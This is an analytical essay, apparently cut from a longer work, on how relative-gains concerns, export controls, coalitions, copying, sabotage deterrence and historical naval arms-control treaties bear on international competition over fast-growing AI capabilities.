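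A one-off gain is less dangerous under exponential growth. Suppose two equal actors make a deal that immediately adds 10 percent to A's resources and 20 percent to B's, but does not otherwise change how they grow. The table compares A's share under this deal with its share under the earlier one. The last column uses the formula in which an actor's growth rate is proportional to its size, with k = 0.05.

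| Year | Deal raises growth to 5% and 6% | One-off gain, equal exponential growth | One-off gain, superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 47.8% | 44.9% |
| 15 | 46.3% | 47.8% | 34.4% |
| 16 | 46.0% | 47.8% | 23.4% |

Superexponential growth makes even a single unequal gain compound. In year 15, A still has 57 percent more than it would have had without the deal, but B has almost twice as much. If AI progress accelerates in this way, a single sale of computing power could matter as much as a lasting change in growth rates.

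### Do governments act on relative gains?

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, studies Britain's continued trade with Germany before 1914 and American trade with Japan before the Second World War. He concludes that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. Alliances can shift, so a state gains little security by cutting trade with one rival, and doing so may make that rival more hostile.

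The United States was warier of Japan in the late 1980s. The two countries had agreed to develop a fighter aircraft, the FSX, and American officials objected that the shared technology would help Japan build a competing aircraft industry. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains influenced American policy towards Japan. Liberman replies that such studies do not separate concern for security from concern for prosperity. An official who cared only about American income could also have opposed the FSX deal, because a Japanese competitor might take American sales.

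*The Moral Economy of the American Crowd* (2018) reports a 1990 poll in which 86 percent of Americans preferred slower American growth with the United States still ahead of Japan, and 9 percent preferred faster growth with Japan overtaking it. People with graduate degrees answered similarly. The majority's preference is close to A's choice in the compounding example, but the question did not mention military danger, so many respondents may simply have wanted their country to be first.

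American policy on advanced chips is a clearer case, because refusing to sell them costs American companies revenue. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in some of them, including advanced chips. CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a think-tank commentary on the speech, lists investment in American science and support for technical talent as other parts of his programme.

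The title of a December 2024 US Commerce Department announcement, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), states a narrower aim, which is to restrict China's ability to produce advanced chips for military uses. A government with that aim could still sell chips with little military value, whereas one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to refuse almost anything that speeds up its rival. Companies can reason the same way, as Anthropic did in its redactions to METR's assessment.

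### What a rivalry coefficient builds in

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that countries competing over AI care directly about each other's progress:

security utility = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, is above zero. Grieco's formula ranks deals the same way if ψ = k/(1 + k), so Lieshout's k of 0.7 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.41. In Grieco's version, ψ stays below 1 however large k becomes. Catalini and colleagues set no such limit. If ψ is above 1, a country would give up one unit of capability to make its rival lose one.

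Catalini and colleagues conclude that countries will cut AI safety to the minimum, because safety work slows the growth of capability. This result comes from leaving the harm from accidents out of the utility function, and it does not depend on rivalry. In the model, a country's own safety work doesn't change its rival's capability, so it lowers the country's utility by the same amount whether ψ is zero or five. They justify the omission by arguing that the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. Governments may well think this way, but the model assumes it instead of explaining it.

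Using a fixed ψ also largely determines in advance whether compounding gains would lead A to refuse a deal. If A judges its deal with B using a ψ of 0.5, it prefers the results of the deal to those of no deal until year 48. After that it would rather have refused, even though it is 2.6 times as rich as it would have been without the deal. A smaller ψ only delays the change, because B's resources keep growing relative to A's. The formula therefore treats a rival that could never attack the same as one that could. Powell's approach avoids this problem, but it requires an estimate of what a lead in AI would let a country do.

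### Chips, shared research and slowdowns

Whether to sell chips to a rival depends largely on how quickly the rival can use them. Grinberg's *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) argues that states at war often keep trading in products that the enemy cannot turn into military power before the war ends, and that they ban more products if they expect a long war. Grinberg's book *Trade in War* adds that a state may keep selling even a product the enemy can use quickly if it needs the revenue for its long-term security.

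AI chips can add to a rival's research within months, but selling them also earns a great deal of money, so this reasoning does not clearly favour a ban or a sale. Scarcity strengthens the case for a ban. Suppose the seller's country has 100 units of computing power, its rival has 30, and a factory produces another 10. If the rival buys them, the seller's country has 2.5 times as much as the rival. If companies at home use them, it has 3.7 times as much. The sale reduces this lead by less if the factory can supply both.

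Sharing research is harder to reverse than selling chips or providing cloud computing. A country can stop future chip deliveries or cut off a rival's cloud access, but it cannot take back research it has already shared. Compounding is therefore more of a concern, because the usual remedy of cancelling the deal may not work.

Shared ideas can also help the leader more than the follower. Under the earlier assumption, capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power, multiplied by computing power. If a leader has 100 units of computing power, a follower has 50 and both have algorithms of quality 40, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If joint research raises the quality of both sides' algorithms to 80, the leader becomes 3.2 times as capable as the follower, because the follower lacks the computing power to use the improvement fully. In this case the follower,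 rather than the leader, has a reason to refuse.

Rivalry can make a mutual slowdown more attractive. If both sides give up 10 units of capability, each counts its rival's loss as a gain of 10 × ψ. With a ψ of 0.41, that gain is 4.1 units, so the slowdown is worthwhile for each side if it reduces the expected harm from accidents by at least 5.9 units, instead of the 10 needed if neither side cared about the other's loss. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that cooperation can reduce both the risks the two sides face and the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage.

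The sides may still disagree about how to share the slowdown. Suppose the leader grows at 60 percent a year and the follower at 30. Halving both rates would reduce the growth gap from 30 points to 15, which favours the follower. Cutting both rates by 15 points would leave the gap at 30 points and remove half of the follower's growth but only a quarter of the leader's.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states with a capability gap between them, each of which can race or pause. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the follower is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In the model, a state can also lose the race but remain safe. A state that expects its rival to use a lead against it would value that outcome less and be less willing to pause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that, in practice, governments say they support responsible AI, but international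 coordination falters because each wants the lead.

Even a fair slowdown may fail if one side can cheat and gain a lead before the other notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this choice by setting the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of a catastrophe at 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then better for the cheater than keeping the agreement if its chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is more than 56 percent. That chance of winning may stay close to half if the other side notices quickly. With a growth gap of 30 points, a cheater that starts level is 2.5 percent ahead after a month but 35 percent ahead after a year.

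## What can a coalition do against a growth rate?

If a fast-growing actor will not accept a slowdown, its rivals can take away some of its resources, reduce its growth rate, or raise their own. The theorem that a majority can always act in time does not show which of these helps most. For an actor that grows 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, the table gives the years until that actor holds half of all resources under each option.

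| Share now | No action | Rivals destroy half its resources | Rivals cut the gap to 20 points | Rivals cut the gap to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 12.1 | 14.7 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Losing half its resources delays an actor at 20 percent as much as losing a third of its growth gap. The cut in growth causes the longer delay if the actor is smaller, and the loss of resources does if it is larger. Measures against growth are therefore most useful early, when the actor still looks harmless and a coalition is hardest to assemble.

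All these measures only postpone the leader's majority. Rivals can prevent it only by closing the gap in growth rates, though not every rival has to keep up. Suppose the leader has 20 percent of all resources, a group of allies with another 20 percent matches its growth rate, and everyone else grows more slowly. The leader's share then rises towards half but never passes it. If the matching group starts with 30 percent, the leader's share never passes 40 percent.

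Free-riding is less dangerous when a coalition competes by growing than when it fights a war. A military coalition can spare fewer members as the leader grows, but one that competes by growing needs only enough members to match the leader's size and growth rate. The countries that stay out don't give the leader a majority, but they end up with very little power of their own.

### Pooling resources

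Combining four economies that each grow at 5 percent a year produces one larger economy that still grows at 5 percent. Pooling raises growth only if growth depends on scale, as it does when growth is superexponential. In the earlier formula, an actor's growth rate is proportional to its size, with k = 0.05. If the leader starts at 1 and four rivals start at 0.5 each and stay separate, the leader goes from a third of the total to half in about 13 years. If the rivals form one trading bloc that grows like a single economy, the leader's share falls to 14 percent within eight years. Even two of the four would match the leader's growth if they pooled their resources.

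Pooling computing power can also raise a coalition's total capability, especially if its members already have good algorithms. In the earlier example, capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power, multiplied by computing power. Suppose the leader has 100 units of each, for a capability of 10,000. Four rivals have equally good algorithms but only 50 units of computing power each, so each has a capability of 2,500, or 10,000 in total. A joint project with all 200 units would have a capability of 20,000, twice the leader's. But if the rivals' algorithms had a quality of only 50, the joint project would have a capability of 10,000, the same as the four rivals' total when working separately.

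The benefit of joint research depends on how much the members' past work overlaps. If four companies have all made the same discoveries, they gain nothing by sharing them, but they can divide up future work and accumulate research four times as fast. If their discoveries are all different, each company immediately has four times as much past research to build on. With returns to research of r = 1.2, this makes their software 5.3 times as efficient. Unless the better software also does the research, their percentage rate of progress then stays about the same, because their joint effort and joint stock of research have both quadrupled.

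Joint research invites free-riding because a member can use the results without contributing much. Suppose a contribution costs one member 10 and is worth 4 to each of the group's four members, including the contributor. The benefits total 16, but the contributor gets back only 4, so nobody contributes voluntarily. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used similar reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to explain why the largest members of an alliance tend to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Computing power and market access are easier to manage, since the group can refuse them to members that do not contribute.

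The leader can also try to win over coalition members by offering them its technology, which is the most attractive available. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the US Commerce Department invited industry groups in March 2026 to propose complete packages of American AI technology for export. China is competing for partners too. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) quote a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman promising easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

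After ten years, a country that grows at 10 percent a year with the leader's technology is about 65 percent richer than if it had grown at 5 percent without it. Only a very worried government would refuse that offer. But the leader may withdraw it once the coalition has collapsed and the leader no longer needs the country's cooperation.

A large advantage of pooling over any measure that harms the leader is that the coalition does not need to know how fast the leader is growing. If it overestimates the threat, its members still benefit from the shared research and larger market, whereas a mistaken embargo or attack brings them only losses.

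### Withholding what the leader needs

The longest-running attempt to hold back a rival by denying it technology was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan kept common lists of goods whose sale to the Soviet bloc they restricted. No treaty bound the members, every decision had to be unanimous, and each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

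CoCom shortened its control lists in 1954 and again in 1958, although the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one and a coalition worried about growth rates should have tightened its controls. The European members had more trade to lose than the United States did, and Britain led them in pressing for more. The same disagreement returned in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States dropped its sanctions within months.

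Individual companies also had a strong reason to cheat. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. The companies kept the profit, and the whole alliance faced submarines that were harder to find.

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. But central planning would have held it back anyway, so it is hard to tell how much CoCom contributed. CoCom's members were also richer and more advanced than their target, whereas a coalition against the leader in AI would try to withhold things from the actor with the best technology.

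The United States has used a similar method against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which also produce the equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

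It is much harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese progress, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without them. Cotra's division of progress into computing power and algorithms gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose Chinese capability would otherwise grow at 60 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from training compute. If the controls halved the growth of compute, capability would grow at 45 percent a year, 15 percentage points slower than a rival that stayed at 60.

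The effect could be larger, because researchers also need chips for experiments, or smaller, because a company can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy domestic ones. Rendall and colleagues point to repeated loosening of the controls, including permission for the American company Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American chip companies lose sales under a ban, so they have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

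One practical advantage of chip controls is that governments can count chips more easily than they can measure research productivity. But the leading country is using the controls to hold back a follower, which widens the growth gap. A coalition that wanted to slow the leader would need help from countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking machines, advanced chips and memory. All three rely on the United States for security, so an American leader could probably persuade them to stay out.

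China has some leverage of its own. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* reports that on September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company in which listed entities together owned at least half. Ten days later, China announced new export controls on rare earths and other materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a Chinese spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the American rule, and that some of them applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology.

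Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. A follower that controls an essential input can evidently make the leader reconsider, at least for a while. But such pressure also gives the leader a reason to find another supplier, so a coalition may be able to use it at full strength only once.

### Why denial can provoke an attack

An actor that holds 20 percent of all resources and grows faster than the rest is still much weaker than a coalition of everyone else. If the coalition cuts off the actor's supplies, the actor has to choose between slower growth and a war it will probably lose. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why it might choose war.

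In one model, a strong state can restrict a weaker state's access to resources and markets, and so take part of what the weaker state produces. The weaker state can keep only about what it could expect to win by fighting. It therefore invests too little, since others will take much of the return. Peace on these terms wastes wealth, and if it wastes more than the two sides would lose by fighting, no bargain can prevent war.

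As an example that is not in the paper, suppose a state that invests I units produces 20 × √I. If the state keeps all its output, it does best to invest 100 units, which produces 200 and leaves a net gain of 100.

| Share of output the state keeps | Investment | Output | Net gain to both sides | Lost compared with keeping everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 60% | 36 | 120 | 84 | 16 |
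| 30% | 9 | 60 | 51 | 49 |

In the two-period version of the model, the loss occurs only in the second period, but war is costly to both sides in both periods. A state that cares equally about the two periods therefore fights if the cost of war per period is less than half the loss. That threshold is about 24 units for the state that keeps 30 percent and 8 for the state that keeps 60 percent, so a costly war can make sense for the weaker state but not the stronger one, even though the weaker state is less likely to win.

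This reverses the usual commitment problem, because the stronger state can't promise to leave the weaker one's growth alone. Monteiro and Debs find that a state may start such a war even while it is rising, because victory would let it grow faster still.

Their main example is Japan in 1941. Its economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. At that pace, Japan would have needed almost four more decades to catch up. In July 1941 Japan began advancing into South-East Asia to secure oil and other resources, and the United States responded with an oil embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

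Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, add that growth can weaken a country in war if it depends on imports that an enemy could block. The following figures are a simplified illustration, which assumes that each unit of military strength requires one unit of industry and one of raw materials, and that a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength.

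| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's strength | 100 | 120 |
| Follower's industry | 40 | 80 |
| Follower's domestic raw materials | 30 | 33 |
| Follower's chance with open trade | 29% | 40% |
| Follower's chance under blockade | 23% | 22% |

The follower doubles its industry, yet its chance of winning under a blockade falls slightly because it cannot supply the new factories from its own territory. If it expects a war eventually, it may prefer to fight now. Bonfatti and O'Rourke report that Japanese industrial output grew by 6.7 percent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States. But just before the war Japan produced only a fifth of the crude oil and a sixth of the iron ore it used, and in 1936 it bought two thirds of its oil from the United States.

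Lee's table of power shifts lists Japan as declining relative to the United States from 1933 to 1941, while Monteiro and Debs count it as rising. The difference comes largely from the starting date, because the American economy shrank after 1929 in the Great Depression and recovered strongly after 1933. If Japanese leaders judged the trend by the more recent years, the ordinary theory of preventive war would be enough to explain their decision.

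The embargo was also a reaction to conquest. Japan had taken Manchuria in the early 1930s and invaded the rest of China in 1937, partly because its officers already feared dependence on foreign supplies. The United States tightened its restrictions in stages from July 1940, and Japan treated each step as proof that it needed an empire. The case is therefore better evidence of why Japan attacked in 1941 than of why it was expanding. It also shows how badly a government can misjudge the severity of its own measures, since President Roosevelt had not planned a complete oil embargo but the officials who carried out his policy turned it into one.

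A coalition could hold denial in reserve. In 1912 British leaders approved plans for economic warfare against Germany, for use only if war broke out. But even an unused threat gives the target a reason to become self-sufficient. Hitler remembered the British blockade of the First World War, and his Four Year Plan of 1936 invested heavily in synthetic oil and rubber. He also wanted to conquer land that could supply Germany with food and raw materials.

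Monteiro and Debs argue that trade institutions can reduce the danger by making it costly for a powerful state to single out one country. In 2018 they thought that China's membership of the World Trade Organization, along with nuclear weapons, would help keep the peace between the United States and China. The chip controls have since weakened the protection that membership provides. Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model suggests that when a coalition withholds imports, this can lead to war only if the imports are needed for military strength. AI chips could serve both military and civilian purposes.

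The chip controls may even reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The fewer of those chips the United States lets China buy, the fewer China would lose if a war stopped production. If American companies received nine tenths of the chips and Chinese companies one tenth, the American companies would lose nine times as many.

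### Copying the leader

A coalition can raise its growth rate with little research of its own by copying the leader, which has already done most of it. Suppose four followers each repeat everything the leader does after a fixed delay. Together they remain larger than the leader as long as it grows less than fourfold during that delay. The delay must therefore be less than two years if the leader doubles in size every year, and less than two months if it doubles every month.

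Free-riding does little harm here, and may even help. A company that copies the leader and releases its own model openly lets every other follower benefit, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in early 2025. Nobody needs to organize a coalition or estimate the leader's growth rate. But followers need something to copy, and the leader can restrict its publications, delay its releases or keep its best models for internal use.

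Followers can also close off this route to each other. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of some of these technologies, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

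AsiaOne reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write malicious software.

Whether a foreign company installs a model or uses it remotely matters for growth. A company with its own copy can modify it, use it in research and keep it if relations worsen. A company with only remote access can do less with the model, and the supplier can end that access. By selling only remote access, China could earn money from its models while keeping more control over who builds on them.

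AsiaOne also cites an earlier report that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Trivium China, Beijing is moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington is moving to limit their entry. If both countries continue, other states will have fewer good models to copy just as falling behind becomes more damaging.

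Successful copying can also give the leader a reason to attack. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model two states that may acquire a new military technology through their own research or by spying. They assume that once one state has it, the other is at least as likely as before to acquire it in each period, because it knows the technology works and may be able to steal it. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

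Suppose a rival that succeeded in copying the leader would reduce the leader's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points. If the leader thinks the rival has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, it expects to lose 2 points in the coming year. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, it expects to lose 12 points and has a much stronger reason to attack.

The leader may easily get this estimate wrong. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, President Truman wrote himself a note about dropping one on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe find some evidence that American leaders held back partly because they expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to copy the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Followers in AI may therefore be safest while the leader underestimates them, which gives them a reason to hide how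 well their copying is going.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, and this expectation should deter it. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

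If the threat works, it lowers the leader's growth rate and nobody has to attack. If it fails and the rivals attack, they destroy some of the leader's resources but may leave its growth rate unchanged, in which case they would have to keep attacking. To cancel a growth gap of 3 points a year, they would have to destroy about 3 percent of the leader's resources every year. For a gap of 30 points the figure is 26 percent, and for a gap of 100 points it is 63 percent. The leader would very likely retaliate before long.

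A single capable rival might be able to carry out the threat without a large coalition. But that rival would face most of the risk of retaliation, while every other follower would benefit from the delay, so each might wait for another to act. The leader could encourage this waiting by offering its most dangerous rival a share of the gains, and would give up less than if it tried to satisfy everyone.

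Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme also apply to this threat. The critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage probably would not work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who examines what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence.

One of those conditions is surely that both sides know what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but an AI programme can speed up gradually and in secret. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise. If the growth gap is 100 points and a rival takes six months to notice the acceleration, the leader will by then have grown 65 percent relative to the rival.

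The threat must also be believable, which is difficult if it depends on secret access that the rival could remove once it knew about it. If the attacker says nothing, the rival may enter a crisis without knowing that its systems are compromised. Both sides could then expect to win, which is one of the standard explanations for war.

Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let actors build superintelligent AI on widely available hardware. The leader could then move its research out of a few large data centres, and its rivals would have far more targets to find and attack.

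## Has arms control ever limited the pace of a buildup?

Rivals that cannot safely attack a faster-growing state may still persuade it to accept limits. In 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and largely complied. In 1972 the Soviet Union, which had been adding long-range missiles much faster than the United States, agreed to freeze the number of its launchers. But such agreements are rare, and even the successful ones shifted the competition to weapons they did not cover.

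### Whom does each limit favour?

A stock cap limits how much an actor may have, and a rate cap limits how much it may add each year. A quality cap limits how good each unit may be, for example by restricting the size of a ship's guns or banning tests of new warheads.

Suppose a leader has 100 units and grows at 30 percent a year, while a follower has 50 and grows at 10 percent. The table shows the ratio of the leader's units to the follower's under different limits.

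| Limit on both sides | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Growth of at most 10 percent a year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| At most 5 new units a year | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| At most 100 units in total | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The same percentage cap on growth for both sides holds the leader's advantage constant, although the follower still does far better than it would without a limit. The cap also has to be low enough, because at 20 percent it would slow only the leader, which would still have 3.1 times as much as the follower after five years.

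When both sides add 5 units a year, the ratio between them shrinks slowly, because 5 units are a smaller percentage of the leader's total than of the follower's. An equal cap on total stocks lets the follower catch up completely, in this case after a little over seven years, so the leader has more reason to refuse this limit than any other.

Limits on weapon quality usually favour the country with the most weapons, because new designs would make its existing weapons less valuable. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete in the new type without first matching Britain's older fleet.

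### Britain, Germany and the "naval holiday"

Germany's naval laws fixed how many large warships it would begin each year, which made the pace of building an obvious subject for negotiation. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the 1906 law set the rate at three a year, and the 1908 law raised it to four for the next four years. In 1909 the British government also suspected Germany of collecting materials before construction officially began, which would let it finish ships early, and Britain ordered eight large warships that year.

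Talks between Britain and Germany continued on and off from 1908 to 1912. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg offered to build fewer ships in the next few years, but not to reduce the total that the law required. Britain saw little value in facing the same fleet slightly later. Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, but Britain refused. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912 but could not settle either question.

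A month later Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a one-year "naval holiday". In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he said he expected Germany to begin building three capital ships, the largest warships, in 1913 and Britain to begin five in response. If Germany began none, Britain would begin none. The proposal required no treaty or inspections, because Britain could wait to see what Germany did. A capital ship took nearly three years to build, so waiting was fairly safe.

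Churchill wanted Britain to have 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. If Britain had 16 and Germany 10, his proposed naval holiday would have kept Britain's lead at that ratio of 1.6. Building as planned would have produced 21 against 13, a ratio of 1.62.

A pause would have helped Germany a little by another measure, the difference in number of ships between the two fleets, which Churchill argued is what matters in a battle. Britain's surplus would have been six ships instead of eight. But a pause would also have kept Britain's many older battleships useful for longer, because every new German ship reduced their value.

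Churchill repeated his offer of a naval holiday twice in 1913. Under the final terms, according to Maurer (2014), Britain would have dropped four ships and saved £12 million, and Germany would have dropped two and saved £6 million. The Kaiser had already replied that a holiday was possible only between allies. His navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that the idea would strengthen opponents of his programme in parliament. A pause might also have left shipyard workers unemployed. Crowe, who in 1907 had been willing to let Germany build whatever fleet it wanted, now thought it highly dangerous to negotiate with such an unscrupulous adversary.

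Historians disagree about whether Churchill meant his offer of a naval holiday. The encyclopedia article dismisses talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer considers the offer sincere. Churchill wrote in May 1914 that he did not expect an agreement, and a German refusal would help him defend naval spending at home. He may have wanted a deal and also seen the advantages of being turned down.

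Britain and Germany came close to an unwritten limit. In March 1913, according to The Spectator, Churchill said both governments practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets, although they had made no bargain. Germany also found it much harder than Britain to raise taxes for ships. By the start of the war, Britain had built or begun 45 dreadnoughts and Germany 26, a ratio of 1.7. Germany's faster industrial growth had not made its navy grow faster than Britain's.

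### Ten years without new battleships

The Washington Treaty of 1922 combined all three kinds of limit. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these totals in tons:

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

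The five countries abandoned their building programmes and scrapped many existing ships. They agreed not to begin new capital ships for ten years from November 12, 1921, apart from two for Britain and a few French and Italian replacements. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The countries could modernize old ships only in limited ways, mainly to protect them from aircraft and submarines.

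The United States gave up the most potential growth, since its industry was by far the largest and it could probably have outbuilt everyone else. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, understood this, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty held Japan to three fifths of the American tonnage, but it also limited the American fleet. Without a treaty, Japan's fraction could have become much smaller.

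The United States accepted restraint while it was growing fast, but Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet that American industry could have built, so the country gave up growth that it might not have used. An actor whose growth pays for itself would give up much more under such an agreement.

The halt in capital ships held, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many a country could have. The main navies started building cruisers close to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers. In 1929, Congress approved 15 more cruisers.

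The London Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt in capital ship construction through 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not.

The United States, Britain and Japan could have 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively. The United States agreed not to begin its last three before 1933, 1934 and 1935, or finish them before 1936, 1937 and 1938. Until then, Japan's permitted tonnage would be about 72 percent of the American total instead of 60 percent. This limited the pace of the American buildup without reducing the fleet's final size. Britain had seen little value in a similar German offer in 1909. The delay was worth more to Japan because the treaty would expire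 in 1936, when Japan could ask for better terms.

Japan asked for equality, and the others refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next conference. Britain, the United States and France then signed the London Treaty of 1936, which limited the size and guns of individual ships and required countries to announce their building plans in advance, but did not limit the total size of each fleet.

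Japan then began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit. In 1938 the treaty's members raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 percent expansion of the American navy. By leaving the treaties, Japan had also freed the United States, whose economy was several times larger, from the limits on its navy.

The long halt had also damaged the industries needed to build the next fleet. Britain had lost so much of its capacity to make armour that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia when it rearmed. A rate cap can therefore slow growth even after the cap ends, depending on how quickly each country can rebuild its factories.

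In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order and its rivals want to change it. Although Japan's withdrawal from arms limits fits this argument, its earlier acceptance of them does not. A country that wants to overturn the order may still prefer a limit to an arms race it expects to lose.

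### Why are such agreements so rare?

An arms race, like a war, wastes wealth that two rivals could save with a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the usual explanation for why such deals are rare, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look everywhere. The harder problem is that the inspectors would also learn things that help their own side win a war. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or arm.

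In their model, a state under a limit can invest secretly in weapons at a cost of k per period. With probability λ it succeeds in that period, and if it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what successful cheating would gain compared with being caught, and δ discounts the next period. An agreement can hold if

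δ × (λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is what the cheater risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The table gives the lowest detection rate that would deter cheating if δ is 0.98, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5.

| Chance of building the weapon in one period | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 62% |

Weapons that can be built quickly require much closer monitoring. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough. Aircraft were harder to monitor because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production.

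Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to discover how low its military stocks were. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this is why the interwar powers limited warships but not air or land forces. They note that also banning civilian motor vehicles would have made a limit easier to check, but governments would have lost all the economic benefits of those vehicles.

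The same problem blocked a settlement with Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors needed access to the office responsible for hiding them. That office also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so he refused access, which looked like evidence of hidden weapons.

The *Yamato* suggests that warships were harder to monitor than this argument implies. Foreign governments knew Japan was building large battleships but did not know their full size. The number of ships may be much easier to verify than their quality. However, Japan was no longer bound by the treaties, so this was not an undetected violation.

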